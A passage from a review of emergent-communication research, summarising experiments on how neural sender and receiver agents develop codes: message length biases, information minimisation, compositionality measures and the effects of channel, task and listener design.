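The cause is the receiver, a recurrent network that reads a message one symbol at a time, updates its internal state after each symbol, and guesses from the final state. The states produced by two different messages can diverge over up to 29 updates if the messages have 29 letters, but over only one if they have a single letter. Longer messages can therefore leave the final states much further apart, which makes them easier for the receiver to distinguish.

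Chaabouni and colleagues checked this with untrained networks. Untrained senders had no preference for long messages and behaved like random typists. The researchers also gave messages from several codes to 50 untrained receivers. The trained agents' messages produced final states that were further apart than those produced by the shortest possible code or human words, and further apart than those produced by random typing except with 1,000 symbols. The receivers' bias therefore existed before training. The most common inputs presumably got the longest messages because they made up most of the training, so confusing them would have reduced success the most.

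Unlike the speakers in Kirby's 2001 model, the deep sender had no preference for shorter strings. It gave common inputs shorter messages only once the experimenters penalized it for length. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, a 2024 review, calls the absence of this pattern, known as the law of abbreviation, perhaps the most illustrative mismatch between human and machine languages.

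### Little more information than the task needs

A long message can carry little information, since 29 copies of a letter may carry no more than one. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019) measured how much information agents put into their messages. The sender saw a number from 0 to 255, written as eight binary digits, and sent one of 1,024 symbols. The receiver saw some of the digits and had to output all eight.

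If three digits are hidden from the receiver, the sender must distinguish 2³ = 8 cases, which takes 3 bits of information. Sending the whole number takes 8 bits and earns the same reward. In successful runs, the agents' messages carried close to the minimum number of bits, however many digits were hidden. This held for Gumbel-softmax, REINFORCE and the mixed method in which only the sender learns by reinforcement.

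Counting the possible codes shows that a learner without bias would not do this. With three hidden digits, a code wins if it gives different symbols to any two numbers that look the same to the receiver. Fewer than one in 10^600 winning codes use only eight symbols in total, and a winning code chosen at random would almost always carry more than 7 bits.

The pattern also appeared when agents sorted pictures of two handwritten digits into 2 to 100 classes. The sender passed on little more than the class.

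Kharitonov and colleagues attribute the tendency to the discrete channel. Gumbel-softmax has a setting that controls how closely messages resemble discrete symbols during training, and more discrete messages carried less unnecessary information. During training, messages lost information if they started with too much and gained it if they started with too little. The team suggests that unnecessary distinctions are hard to maintain because both agents must agree on them. The standard training recipe for REINFORCE includes a term that rewards varied messages, which works against this tendency.

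These results describe only successful runs, which made up about 20 per cent of runs with REINFORCE and more than half with the other two methods. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.57 between task success and the information in a language across a wide search of settings, but does not describe this as strict minimisation.

The finding helps explain the success on random numbers. Kharitonov and colleagues calculate that naming one of about 500 categories takes roughly 9 bits (log₂ 500), whereas comparing the average brightness of two pictures takes only a few. Agents that transmit little more than they need will not develop words for dogs and cats if they can win the game without them.

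When reward is the only signal, agents can also send less information than they need. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026), one network saw examples of a rule for transforming a grid and sent eight symbols to a second network, which had to apply the rule to a new grid. When training mixed simple and complex rules from the start, the sender drifted towards the same message for every rule, and the pair solved only 2.3 per cent of new three-step rules. Once a message carries no information, the receiver learns to ignore it, and then no change in the message earns a reward. Pairs that learned the simplest rules first avoided this and solved 15.8 per cent.

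Capone also found that the code depends on the signal the sender learns from. In a test with 239 families of rules, senders trained by reward used only about 50 different messages. An observer who had studied other messages from the same sender could identify the family 9 per cent of the time. When the receiver's exact error was passed back to the sender, the observer succeeded 42 per cent of the time, because each family had its own region of similar messages.

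### Generalisation without compositional codes

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, asked whether agents need a compositional language to communicate about new objects. They used a reconstruction game in which objects had two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values. They also varied the alphabet and the message length, which gave 141 settings for the main analysis, usually with ten runs each. The agents trained on 90 per cent of the objects and were tested on the rest, which combined familiar values in new ways. The analysis included only runs with more than 99.9 per cent success in training.

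Success on new objects depended mainly on the size of the world. It rose from zero with two attributes of ten values each to almost perfect with 100 values each. To separate variety from quantity, a further test used 10,000 objects from each of three worlds. Success was 93 per cent with 100 values per attribute, 67 per cent with 140 and 23 per cent with 200. In the larger worlds each value appeared with a smaller share of the other attribute's values, so the agents had less evidence that the attributes were independent.

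To measure compositionality, Chaabouni and colleagues used topographic similarity and two new scores. Positional disentanglement looks at each position in the message and asks how much more its letter reveals about one attribute than about any other. If s is the letter, a₁ the attribute it reveals most about and a₂ the next, the score for that position is

[I(s; a₁) − I(s; a₂)] / H(s),

where I is the information that the letter gives about an attribute, and H is the total information in the letter. The language's score is the average over all positions, and it reaches 1 if each position describes only one attribute. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement applies the same formula to the number of times each letter occurs, whatever its position.

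At least one of the three scores correlated significantly with success on new objects in only 4 of the 141 settings. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with ten runs a correlation has to reach about 0.8 to pass the team's threshold. The results from one setting are more convincing. Its objects had two attributes of 100 values each, and its messages had three letters from an alphabet of 100. Among runs with more than 98 per cent success on new objects, positional disentanglement ranged from 0.02 to 0.72 and topographic similarity from 0.11 to 0.64.

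Chaabouni and colleagues analysed two languages from this setting, with positional scores of 0.70 and 0.05. Agents using either language had more than 99 per cent success on new objects. The team shuffled the letters at one position across all the messages and counted how often the receiver still got each attribute right.

| Position shuffled | Score 0.70: attribute 1 | Score 0.70: attribute 2 | Score 0.05: attribute 1 | Score 0.05: attribute 2 |
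|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 89% | 69% | 31% | 18% |
| Second | 100% | 3% | 30% | 25% |
| Third | 1% | 100% | 15% | 20% |

In the language that scored 0.70, the third letter mostly indicates attribute 1 and the second mostly indicates attribute 2. The first letter settles the remaining ambiguous cases. In the other language, every letter matters for both attributes, so no letter has a meaning of its own.

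In large worlds the agents also needed more messages than objects, on average at least 5.9 times as many, to succeed even in training. A compositional code in which each position gives one attribute needs only one message per object, so none of the successful languages in those worlds was that compact.

A strongly positional code, one form of compositionality, was still nearly sufficient for generalisation, though not necessary. Among successful runs with a positional score above 0.5, 90 per cent had more than 80 per cent success on new objects, compared with only 11 per cent of those with topographic similarity above 0.5.

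Capone's agents also generalised without an obviously compositional code. Topographic similarity was low and positional disentanglement was near zero. The message for a two-step rule contained the sender's name for one of the steps in at most 4 per cent of cases, compared with about 1 per cent by chance.

### What new learners find easy

Chaabouni and colleagues suspected that compositional codes had a different advantage, which was that new receivers could learn them more easily. To test this, they took pairs of agents that generalised well, fixed the sender and trained new receivers from scratch. With three-letter messages, positional disentanglement correlated at 0.87 with learning speed when the new receiver had the same design as the old one. The correlation was 0.71 for a receiver with a tenth as many hidden units, and 0.35 for a different kind of network that took in the whole message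 at once. The new receivers also did better on objects they had not seen when the code was more compositional. With 12-letter messages and an alphabet of 50, most of these correlations disappeared.

Chaabouni and colleagues compare compositionality to a dominant gene, which may arise by chance but then spreads. Their experiment supports only part of this analogy, because the sender never changed and no code passed through several generations.

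Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, argued that the advantage depends on the task. They wrote the sender's code by hand instead of letting a language emerge, and trained only the receiver. Each object had two attributes with 31 values each. One code sent the two values, so an object with values 5 and 3 became "5, 3". A mixed code sent their difference and sum modulo 31, "2, 8", so the receiver needed both numbers to work out either attribute.

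The table shows how many passes through the training data a receiver needed to learn each code perfectly, and how well it then did on new objects.

| What the receiver must output | Simple code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| The two values | 5.3 passes, 97% | 20.1 passes, 8% |
| Their difference and sum | 20.1 passes, 6% | 5.5 passes, 97% |
| Another mixture of the two | 30.0 passes, 0% | 26.6 passes, 0% |

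Which code did better depended on the task, which supports Kharitonov and Baroni's claim that no code is easy in itself. However, the mixed code did better only when the answer was exactly what the message spelled out, the sum and difference. If those are the attributes, the mixed code is the compositional one. In the ordinary reconstruction game, the simple code was about four times as fast to learn. The result agrees with the experiment on new receivers and shows that researchers must say which attributes a code is compositional about.

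In another experiment, the receiver had to recover a point's two coordinates. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees made each symbol depend on both coordinates, but this made almost no difference. A network's last layer can undo a rotation as easily as it can copy the values. Kharitonov and Baroni suggested that researchers might give up compositionality as a goal and aim directly for codes that agents learn quickly and can use for new objects.

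### The dispute over measurement

Conklin and Smith objected in 2023 that the usual scores fail to identify some compositional languages. Topographic similarity penalises synonyms and free word order, and words with several meanings can also lower the scores. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) restates the argument and proposes four measures of such variation. According to its analysis, emergent languages are compositional but varied, and they can generalise well even with substantial variation. If that is right, the result of Chaabouni and colleagues reflects limits of the scores more than properties of the languages.

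The two-by-two world shows how a score can mislead. The objects are a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square, in that order, and codes A and B come from the earlier example. In the free-order code, r, b, c and s stand for red, blue, circle and square, and one message puts the shape first.

| Code | Messages | Topographic similarity | Positional | Bag of symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
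| A | aa, ab, ba, bb | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | aa, ab, bb, ba | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Free order | rc, rs, cb, bs | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Colour only | aa, aa, bb, bb | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Anyone who knows the four letters can understand every message in the free-order code. Yet its topographic similarity is only 0.5, the same as that of the colour-only code, which leaves out shape. The colour-only code gets the maximum on the other two scores. To exclude such incomplete codes, Chaabouni and colleagues counted only runs in which the agents reliably identified the whole object.

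Free word order and synonyms cannot explain every low score, though. When Chaabouni and colleagues rearranged the letters within each message of the language that scored 0.05, the receiver got no objects right, so order mattered. Shuffling a single position lost much of the information about both attributes, whereas a language with separate words for each attribute, even with synonyms, would lose only one. The parts of this language therefore seem to lack meanings of their own. But the team analyzed only two languages, so the study doesn't show how many low-scoring languages were like this one and how many just had free word order or synonyms.

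Bailey and colleagues accept that a code can generalise without scoring well on compositionality, and that agents can settle on a compositional system that fits the training objects but not new ones. They also report a 2020 study in which Korbak and colleagues compared several measures of compositionality on languages built for the purpose. Only tree reconstruction error classified every language correctly. It tests how well a message can be rebuilt from its parts, but the researcher must already know the parts and the order in which to combine them.

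This requirement explains why Bailey and colleagues still prefer topographic similarity and success on new objects, the only measures researchers have managed to apply when nobody knows the true attributes, as with photographs. Topographic similarity depends only on the sender's messages, while success on new objects also depends on the receiver.

One repair that Bailey and colleagues suggest for topographic similarity is to compare the sets of letters in two messages and ignore their order. The free-order code above then scores 1, but code A falls to 0 because "ab" and "ba" become identical, so no single distance suits every language. For photographs, Bailey and colleagues favour distances taken from the agents' internal representations, which can differ greatly from the original descriptions of the pictures, as they did for Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents.

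### How wide the range is

Deep agents invent a wider range of codes than the hand-built learners that pass a language on. In one setting, codes that worked equally well for new objects ranged from almost entirely entangled to largely positional. By contrast, Smith's two successful learning rules produced a highly compositional language in every run, and Kirby's rule learners repeatedly settled on a few general rules. Some of the difference comes from the size of the channel. Chaabouni and colleagues' agents had a million possible messages for 10,000 objects, while MacLennan's simorgs had eight symbols.

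The codes are still far from a random sample of those that would win the game. An arbitrary one-to-one code for 10,000 objects would have a topographic similarity of almost zero, but every language in that setting that generalised well scored at least 0.11. Deep agents favour codes with some topographic similarity and messages that carry little surplus information, whereas urn learners, which reach every perfect code with equal probability, would favour neither. Recurrent receivers are also biased towards long messages. The sender's design and the learning signal can change the code further, so two experimenters who reward only success may still get different kinds of language.

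## Changing the task, the channel and the agent

When success is the only reward, deep agents' codes depend on details of the design that nobody chose with language in mind. Researchers have therefore varied the design to see what makes a code more structured. A narrower channel or a harder task is a pressure. A different network or training method is a bias, even if nobody writes it down as a learning rule the way Smith did. Many of the changes that made codes more structured combine a pressure with a bias.

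### Fewer symbols and less memory

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, designed a game in which both agents have to speak. The answerer sees one of 64 objects, each with a colour, a shape and a style, and there are four possible values for each attribute. The questioner cannot see the object but has one of six tasks, such as naming its colour and then its shape. In each of two rounds the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. The questioner then names the two values, and each agent gets a reward of 1 if both values are right and −10 if not. The agents learned by REINFORCE on four fifths of the objects.

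The agents solved every training case under all three conditions that Kottur and colleagues tried, but their success on the remaining objects varied.

| Symbols for questions and answers | Answerer's memory | Both values right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 and 64 | Kept | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 and 12 | Kept | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 and 4 | Erased after each round | 74.4% | 94.9% |
| (Random guessing) | | 6.3% | 43.8% |

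The percentages are consistent with a test of 78 cases (13 new objects with six tasks each), so the first two conditions differ by only ten cases.

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions. It used its two replies as a holistic code, a kind of serial number for the whole object, and the agents had no agreed number for a new object. Kottur and colleagues then allowed three symbols for questions, one for each attribute, and twelve for answers, one for each value, but the agents did not use them that way. The questioner conveyed its whole task with its first symbol, and the answerer used its two replies together to pick out one of the 16 possible pairs of values. Twelve symbols over two rounds allow 144 combinations, far more than the answerer needed, and its second reply meant nothing without the first.

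In the last condition, the answerer had four symbols and could not remember the earlier round. The agents now developed a compositional code. The questioner used one symbol to ask for the colour, another for the shape and a third for the style. The reply "1" meant blue after the colour question and triangle after the shape question, in either round.

No other code could have won every round. Two replies from four symbols make 16 combinations, exactly the number of possible answers to a task, so the replies can carry no other information. The questioner needs two different questions for each task, because an answerer without memory gives the same reply to a repeated question. Two tasks that require different attributes cannot share the same pair of questions, since 16 combinations cannot identify all three attributes. Each question therefore serves two kinds of task, such as colour with shape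 and colour with style, and the reply can depend only on the attribute they share, in this case colour.

The small vocabulary limits the channel, and the missing memory limits the agent. Together they ruled out every alternative to a compositional code. Kottur and colleagues changed both at once, so their results do not show what either would do alone. Even though only a compositional code could succeed, the agents failed on a quarter of the new cases. Most of these errors came from the answerer, which gave wrong answers to the right questions, probably because its network had never had to represent that combination of values.

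### Network size and message length

Removing an agent's memory is one way to reduce what it can store. Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, instead varied the size of the whole network. They reasoned that compositional codes take less memory but need more bits per message. An agent that gives an arbitrary name to each combination of five shapes and five colours must store 25 entries, but each message needs only 5 bits. With a compositional code it stores ten entries, one for each shape and one for each colour, but each message needs 6 bits, 3 for the shape and 3 for the colour.

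Resnick and colleagues expected compositional codes to appear only when the network had enough weights to learn the rules but too few to memorise its training objects, and when the message was long enough to tell all the objects apart.

Resnick and colleagues used objects with six attributes of ten values each, which makes a million possible objects. Messages were 19 to 25 bits long. Distinguishing a million objects takes 20 bits, but a code with a separate block for each attribute needs 24, or 4 per attribute. The networks had between about 72,000 and 1.5 million weights, and the researchers ran each combination of network size and message length ten times. To score a language, they divided the positions in the message among the six attributes, measured how much uncertainty about each attribute remained after reading its own positions, and kept the division that left the least. A score of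 0 means that each attribute has its own part of the message.

The experiments found the lower end of the range. No network solved the task with 20 bits or fewer. With a 24-bit channel, every network size above the minimum produced at least one perfectly compositional code. Larger networks could also solve the task with somewhat shorter messages, too short for a fully compositional code. Networks with fewer than about 366,000 weights sometimes failed to learn the whole language even with 22 bits or more, while larger ones almost always succeeded.

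The experiments did not find the upper limit on network size, above which networks would memorise objects instead of forming compositional codes. One network with 971,400 weights memorised its training objects, getting all of them right and none of the validation objects, but such cases were rare. Resnick and colleagues suggest that the networks may still have been too small to memorise so many objects, or that their architecture may favour compositional codes.

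The first guess fits the main experiment, where a list of a million 24-bit messages would take 24 million bits, far more than the networks had weights. But Resnick and colleagues also tested networks of up to 1.7 million weights in a smaller world with four attributes and 10,000 objects, where the whole list takes at most 180,000 bits. They found no upper limit on network size there either. If a weight can store roughly a bit, these networks had ample room to memorise the list and still mostly learned the rules, which suggests a bias in the network or its training. Unlike the pressure from message length or the restriction that network size puts on the learner, this preference for rules came with the standard components.

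### Noise, and why some bias is unavoidable

Kuciński, Korbak and colleagues (2021), in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases*, prove that a compositional language cannot emerge without some bias in both the training method and the data. They show that if every combination of attributes is equally common, swapping the descriptions of any two objects leaves all the frequencies unchanged, so a learner can't work out from the data which attributes are the real ones.

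In the two-by-two world, code B is code A with two messages swapped, so its second letter shows whether the two attributes match. Code B is also compositional if "matching" counts as an attribute. Whenever there are exactly as many messages as objects, every one-to-one code is compositional for some choice of attributes, so something other than the frequencies must single out colour and shape.

The theorem doesn't show how strong the bias must be. It treats objects only as labels, but red things in photographs share pixels, so a network that responds to shared pixels already has a basis for grouping them. Urn learners are the extreme case because they treat every object as unrelated to every other, so nothing singles out any attributes.

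Kuciński and colleagues then asked what would favour code A. They added a noisy channel, which sometimes replaces a letter with another at random. If each letter in the two-by-two world has a 10 per cent chance of changing, the receiver gets 0.2 attributes wrong on average with code A, because each changed letter makes one attribute wrong. With code B, the average rises to 0.28, because a change to the first letter produces the message for an object that differs in both attributes.

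This favours code A only if the agents lose more for two wrong attributes than for one. If every mistake carried the same loss, noise would favour neither code, since both would fail in 19 per cent of rounds. The second theorem therefore assumes that the loss grows with the number of wrong attributes. Under this assumption, the compositional codes are exactly the one-to-one codes with the lowest loss, as long as a letter is more likely to survive than to turn into any particular other letter. The noise is a pressure from the channel, but defining the graded loss requires specifying what the attributes are.

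In the experiments, the sender saw pictures of objects in four shapes and four colours and sent two letters from an alphabet of five. Over 100 runs at each noise level, average topographic similarity rose from 0.79 without noise to 0.87 when letters changed 10 per cent of the time, then fell as noise increased further. Success in the game fell throughout. The best noise level depended on the game, and was 24 per cent with an alphabet of eight letters and 8 per cent with three attributes. With only four letters, just enough for 16 objects, training became unstable and the benefit of noise was hard to detect. Kuciński and colleagues warn that in other settings noise could favour error-correcting codes that are not compositional.

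Even without noise, these agents scored 0.79, whereas a random one-to-one code with five letters would average at most 0.2. Most of the structure therefore came from something other than noise, and two further experiments help to identify it. In one, the researchers cut each picture into square tiles and shuffled them. With the smallest tiles, success fell from 97 to 53 per cent, which shows how much the sender's image-processing network relied on whole shapes. The languages also became less compositional.

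In the other, they left the pictures alone but changed what the receiver had to output. The receiver normally had one output for colour and one for shape. Kuciński and colleagues assigned the 16 combinations at random to pairs of made-up labels and trained the receiver to produce those instead. The languages became compositional with respect to the made-up labels instead of colour and shape. This two-part output was the strongest of the biases they studied. Through it, the designers tell the agents how to divide up the pictures, even though it looks like a neutral part of the game.

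The agents did poorly when the researchers withheld some combinations of shape and colour from training. Their messages for the withheld objects did not follow the compositional pattern they had learned, but about 50 more updates on the full set of objects corrected much of this.

### A lazy speaker and an impatient listener

Chaabouni and colleagues' receivers were biased towards long messages, and a penalty on length could reverse the pattern. In *LazImpa*, Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020) looked for changes that would make messages as short as human words. They used the same kind of game, with 1,000 inputs, 40 symbols and messages of up to 30 symbols, and changed both agents.

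The speaker became "lazy", which means that its loss grew with the length of its messages. If |m| is the length of a message, the extra term is

α × |m|, where α = accuracy^45 / 10.

The high power keeps the penalty close to zero until the agents communicate well. For a 30-symbol message, the penalty adds about 0.03 to the loss at 90 per cent accuracy and about 1.9 at 99 per cent. The agents can therefore explore long messages first and shorten them later. Rita and colleagues report that applying the penalty too early prevents an efficient code from developing.

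The ordinary listener, which reads the whole message before guessing, was replaced with an "impatient" one that guesses after every symbol. Its loss is the average error of these guesses, so a message that identifies the input at the third symbol gives a much lower loss than one that does so at the thirtieth.

| | Average length | Average length, weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agents | 29.6 | 29.9 |
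| Lazy speaker, impatient listener | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| Words in four human languages | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Shortest possible code | 3.0 | 2.3 |

With both changes, common inputs got the shortest messages, as in human languages. To see how much of each message mattered, Rita and colleagues replaced one symbol at a time and checked whether the listener's answer changed. In the standard agents' messages, only about three of thirty symbols made a difference, and these came at the very end. The modified agents put the informative symbols first, though about two fifths of their symbols still made no difference.

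Neither change was enough alone. When only the listener was impatient, common inputs got shorter messages than rare ones, but messages stopped growing at about 20 symbols and never became short. When only the speaker was lazy, messages did not shrink at all. The information was at the end of the messages, so any shortening removed it and lowered accuracy, which turned off the penalty on length.

Human speakers are also under pressure to avoid long messages. Impatience is harder to classify. It gives an advantage to messages that a listener can interpret early, and Rita and colleagues compare it to the way people predict what a speaker is about to say. But it leaves the listener's network almost unchanged and alters the error the network learns from. A penalty on effort, the kind of pressure that worked in Kirby's hand-built model of irregular words, could not overcome the deep agents' bias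 until the designers also changed what the listener learned.

### The loss has two parts

Impatience changed the speaker's language by changing the listener. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, explain why the listener matters so much. Once a speaker has a code, the best possible listener applies Bayes' rule to it. If p(x) is the probability of object x and π(m | x) is the probability that the speaker sends message m for it, this listener gives x the probability

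p(x) π(m | x) / Σ p(x′) π(m | x′),

where the sum runs over all objects. Real listeners fall short of this. The agents' loss in the reconstruction game therefore splits exactly into two parts:

loss = information loss + co-adaptation loss.

The information loss is the uncertainty that even the best possible listener would have, and it is zero when every message stands for a single object. The co-adaptation loss measures how far the actual listener's guesses are from the best ones.

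For example, a speaker might send the same message for a red circle and a red square, which are equally common. The best listener gives each a probability of one half, and the information loss for this message is 1 bit. If the actual listener instead gives the circle 0.8 and the square 0.2, the average loss is about 1.32 bits, and the extra 0.32 bits are the co-adaptation loss. Training the listener can remove only this extra loss, because removing the other 1 bit requires the speaker to use different messages for the two objects.

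If the listener were always optimal, the speaker would need only an unambiguous code, and any of the 100! such codes in the ten-by-ten game would work. The speaker has a reason to prefer an easily learned code only because real listeners are imperfect. In this sense the pressure towards structure comes from the listener's limitations, much as the transmission bottleneck in Smith's simulations came from learners who heard only part of the language.

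Rita and colleagues tested this with objects of six attributes and ten values each. The agents trained on 4,000 of the million objects and could send ten symbols from an alphabet of ten, so the channel was far wider than necessary. To estimate the two losses, the researchers froze the speaker and trained a fresh listener on its messages until it could do no better. The information loss fell to almost zero for both training objects and new ones, so the speakers' codes were unambiguous. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but rose on new ones, because the listener was memorising the training objects and the speaker was adjusting its code to that listener.

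One way to limit this is to give the listener new random weights after every update of the speaker and then train it for a set number of steps. With fewer than about 50 steps, the listener learned too little. Between 50 and 250 steps, the agents did well on both old and new objects, but beyond 250 their success on new objects collapsed. The table compares this remedy with others that need less computation, all applied to the listener. Success is the average share of attributes that a newly trained listener got right for new objects.

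| Listener | Success on new objects | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained continuously, as usual | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Dropout, which switches off random units during training | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| No layer normalisation | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Weight decay, which penalises large weights | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Weight decay and no layer normalisation | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Reset each time, stopped when validation results worsen | 0.95 | 0.39 |
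| Reset each time, best fixed number of steps | 0.95 | 0.42 |

The same measures had much less effect when applied to the speaker. Across the different numbers of steps, success on new objects and topographic similarity rose and fell together. This seems to contradict Chaabouni and colleagues' finding that the two are almost unrelated. Rita and colleagues explain that listeners trained in the usual way all overfit, and their scores are so similar that a correlation would hardly show.

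In games with photographs, controlling the listener helped most when training data were scarce. With 1 per cent of a collection of celebrity faces for training, success on new pictures rose from 0.39 to 0.69, but with the whole collection it rose only from 0.94 to 0.97. The gains in the photograph games did not come with higher topographic similarity, so the link between the two found with attribute lists may not extend to photographs.

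Rita and colleagues overstate the case when they conclude that compositionality emerged purely from trial and error, without environmental factors or inductive biases. The channel and the task stayed the same, so the pressure did not come from the environment. But resetting a listener and stopping its training early influence which solutions it reaches, and a limit on training that keeps a network from memorising is an inductive bias. Their listener also had a separate output for each attribute, the feature Kuciński and colleagues had found so influential. Resets have a counterpart in hand-built models, where each newborn learner starts without a language.

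### Talking about sets instead of single objects

In the games so far, agents have to identify one object, and they can often do that from some accidental detail. Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, changed the task to make such details less useful. A teacher saw target pictures and distractors and sent one message, and a student had to decide which pictures were targets. In the ordinary reference game, all the targets were copies of a single picture. In the set game, the targets were different pictures of one kind, such as ten red triangles, and both agents saw the same pictures. In the concept game, the student saw different examples from the teacher's.

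The first set of pictures showed coloured shapes, with concepts such as "red triangle", "blue" and "blue or rectangle". Another set contained photographs of birds, and each species was a concept. Mu and Goodman measured how consistently messages matched concepts, using a score that is about 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly.

| Game | Success on new concepts, shapes | Match, shapes | Success on new concepts, birds | Match, birds |
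|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 98% | 0.04 | 89% | 0.05 |
| Set | 87% | 0.59 | 78% | 0.17 |
| Concept | 75% | 0.66 | 73% | 0.26 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. The agents did worse in the harder games but developed much more consistent languages. Teachers in the concept game usually sent the same five symbols for red triangles, whereas teachers in the single-object game sent many different messages for them. Languages also became more structured as the number of targets grew. Agents trained on sets could also play the single-object game successfully, but agents trained on single objects did badly with sets.

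The change clearly puts pressure on the agents to describe colour and shape, since those are what ten red triangles have in common, and a message about one picture's shading would not help with the rest. The network may also help, because the teacher averages the representations of the individual targets, which tends to cancel whatever is peculiar to one picture. The designers also choose which sets to show. Agents that see groups sorted by colour and shape get a strong hint about which attributes matter, so we can't tell from their languages whether they would have found those attributes unaided.

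The result can depend heavily on the agent. *CTD* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2025), a recent extension, trains agents in two steps. In the first, targets share a single concept, such as blue. In the second, agents must combine concepts to describe new pictures, such as a blue triangle. The sender chooses its words from a codebook, a list of vectors adjusted during training, by picking the entries closest to its representation of the picture. On several datasets, these agents reached perfect accuracy and perfectly compositional messages, in some cases without further training in the second step.

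Carmeli and colleagues consider games with several targets crucial and hold that discrete symbols alone do not produce compositional codes. However, the two-step training did not help agents that made messages discrete with Gumbel-softmax or another common method, so the task and the codebook were both necessary. The researchers also set each message's length to the number of concepts in the description, so the agents did not have to discover how many words they needed.

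### Signalling while acting

In the signalling game, agents only communicate. Agents that also move and act in a simulated world may never start to use the channel. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) call this a joint exploration problem in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. A new speaker sends random symbols, so a listener does best to ignore them, and the speaker then has nothing to learn from, as in Capone's failed runs. The usual bonus for varied behaviour makes this worse by pushing the speaker towards randomness.

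Eccles and colleagues added two terms to the agents' losses. The first encourages the speaker to send different symbols in different situations, by favouring a wide spread of symbols overall and a moderate, fixed amount of randomness in any one situation. Training went badly when the target was no randomness at all. The second rewards the listener for acting differently than it would without the messages. To measure this difference, the program runs the listener's network twice, once with the messages and once with zeros in their place, and compares the probabilities of each action.

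They tested the terms in two games. In the first, each agent saw a picture of a handwritten digit, the speaker sent one of 20 symbols, and the listener had to give the sum of the two digits. Without communication, the listener can only guess the speaker's digit, so it is right one time in ten. In the second, called Treasure Hunt, one agent could see treasure at the bottom of a tunnel but not reach it, and the other could reach it but had to search four tunnels. The table shows the share of 50 runs in which agents did clearly better than they could without communicating.

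| Extra terms | Adding digits | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listener only | 88% | 64% |
| Speaker only | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

In the digit game, the listener's term first increased what the speaker could gain by communicating, which gave the speaker something to learn from, and then increased the listener's own possible gain. The speaker's term did the same for the listener first, then for the speaker.

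The agents often stopped at a partial solution. In a typical Treasure Hunt run, the agent that could see the treasure reported only on the rightmost tunnel, using one symbol that meant, about 75 per cent of the time, that the treasure was there. To check that the other agent was acting on the messages, Eccles and colleagues replaced the messages with that symbol. The second agent then reached the rightmost tunnel after about 36 steps instead of 101.

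Both extra terms build biases directly into the agents, but these biases are weak in that they don't specify which symbol should mean what, or whether messages should have parts. Most behaviour that satisfies them is useless for the task, since a speaker could vary its symbols with irrelevant details and a listener could react to them in harmful ways. The terms only get the agents to use the channel, and the agents must learn to use it helpfully from the task's reward. No run in the digit game succeeded with an alternative term that rewarded the speaker for influencing the listener. Eccles and colleagues explain that a speaker can influence a listener without its messages depending on anything it has seen.

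Werner and Dyer's blind males and sighted females had a similar division of knowledge and ability, but their signals evolved without such help. Selection acted on a varied population of animals, so the search didn't depend on two agents changing at the same time. That difference may explain why the problem is more prominent in deep agents, but nobody has compared the two methods in the same world.

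The problem doesn't always stop deep agents either. Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *From Grunts to Grammar*, trained agents on reward alone, with no extra terms to encourage signalling or listening. Two agents moved on a five-by-five grid, each seeing only the nearest cells and the score of one of two items. They had to pick up the more valuable item together. At each step, each agent could send one of four symbols. In another game, the agents had to collect two items in the order they had appeared and could talk only when they stood next to each other. They succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

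Two agents trained only with each other didn't share one language, however. Each pair succeeded in 98.7 per cent of episodes, but an agent paired with a copy of itself succeeded in only 6.5 per cent. Each agent had learned to understand its partner's signals, but nothing had required it to use them in the same way, so it could not understand the signals it sent.

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues found two ways to improve an agent's success in communicating with a copy of itself. Adding a third agent to the group raised success to 94.4 per cent, presumably because a common language is simpler than a separate one for each partner. Letting each of two agents also play with itself raised it to 96.8 per cent. Real speakers also face the pressure of a larger community, while self-play is a feature of training that corresponds only loosely to people's ability to hear what they say. Batali's earlier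 obverter made agents intelligible to their copies by design, because a speaker chose the message that its own network would interpret best.

The four symbols allowed little structure in a single step, but agents could build up a sequence over an episode. A simple classifier could recover the positions and scores of items from these sequences better than chance, and in the second game also when an item had appeared. So the agents were passing on information about things no longer in view.

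The agents could also do without symbols to some extent. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues switched the channel off and tested them on hard cases, in which both items had high scores. Agents that could see each other succeeded in 60 per cent of episodes, compared with 40 per cent for agents that could not. With the channel on, agents that could not see each other succeeded in 85 per cent. Movements had become signals, as they did in Quinn's evolved agents. An experimenter who wants a language to emerge in such a world has to rule out easier solutions, as Werner and Dyer's second simulation had already suggested.

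### What the experiments have established

Bailey and colleagues think compositional codes clearly require agents to have fewer symbols than meanings, a condition they call productivity pressure. A speaker with a separate symbol for every object never needs to combine symbols, as Kottur and colleagues' first condition illustrates. The limit applies to the vocabulary, not to the number of possible messages. The 2022 agents of Rita and colleagues had ten symbols but 10,000 times as many full-length messages as objects, and they still developed more structured codes when the listener could not memorise. Productivity pressure is not sufficient, because Kottur's agents had only twelve answer symbols for 64 objects in the second condition and still developed a code that was not compositional.

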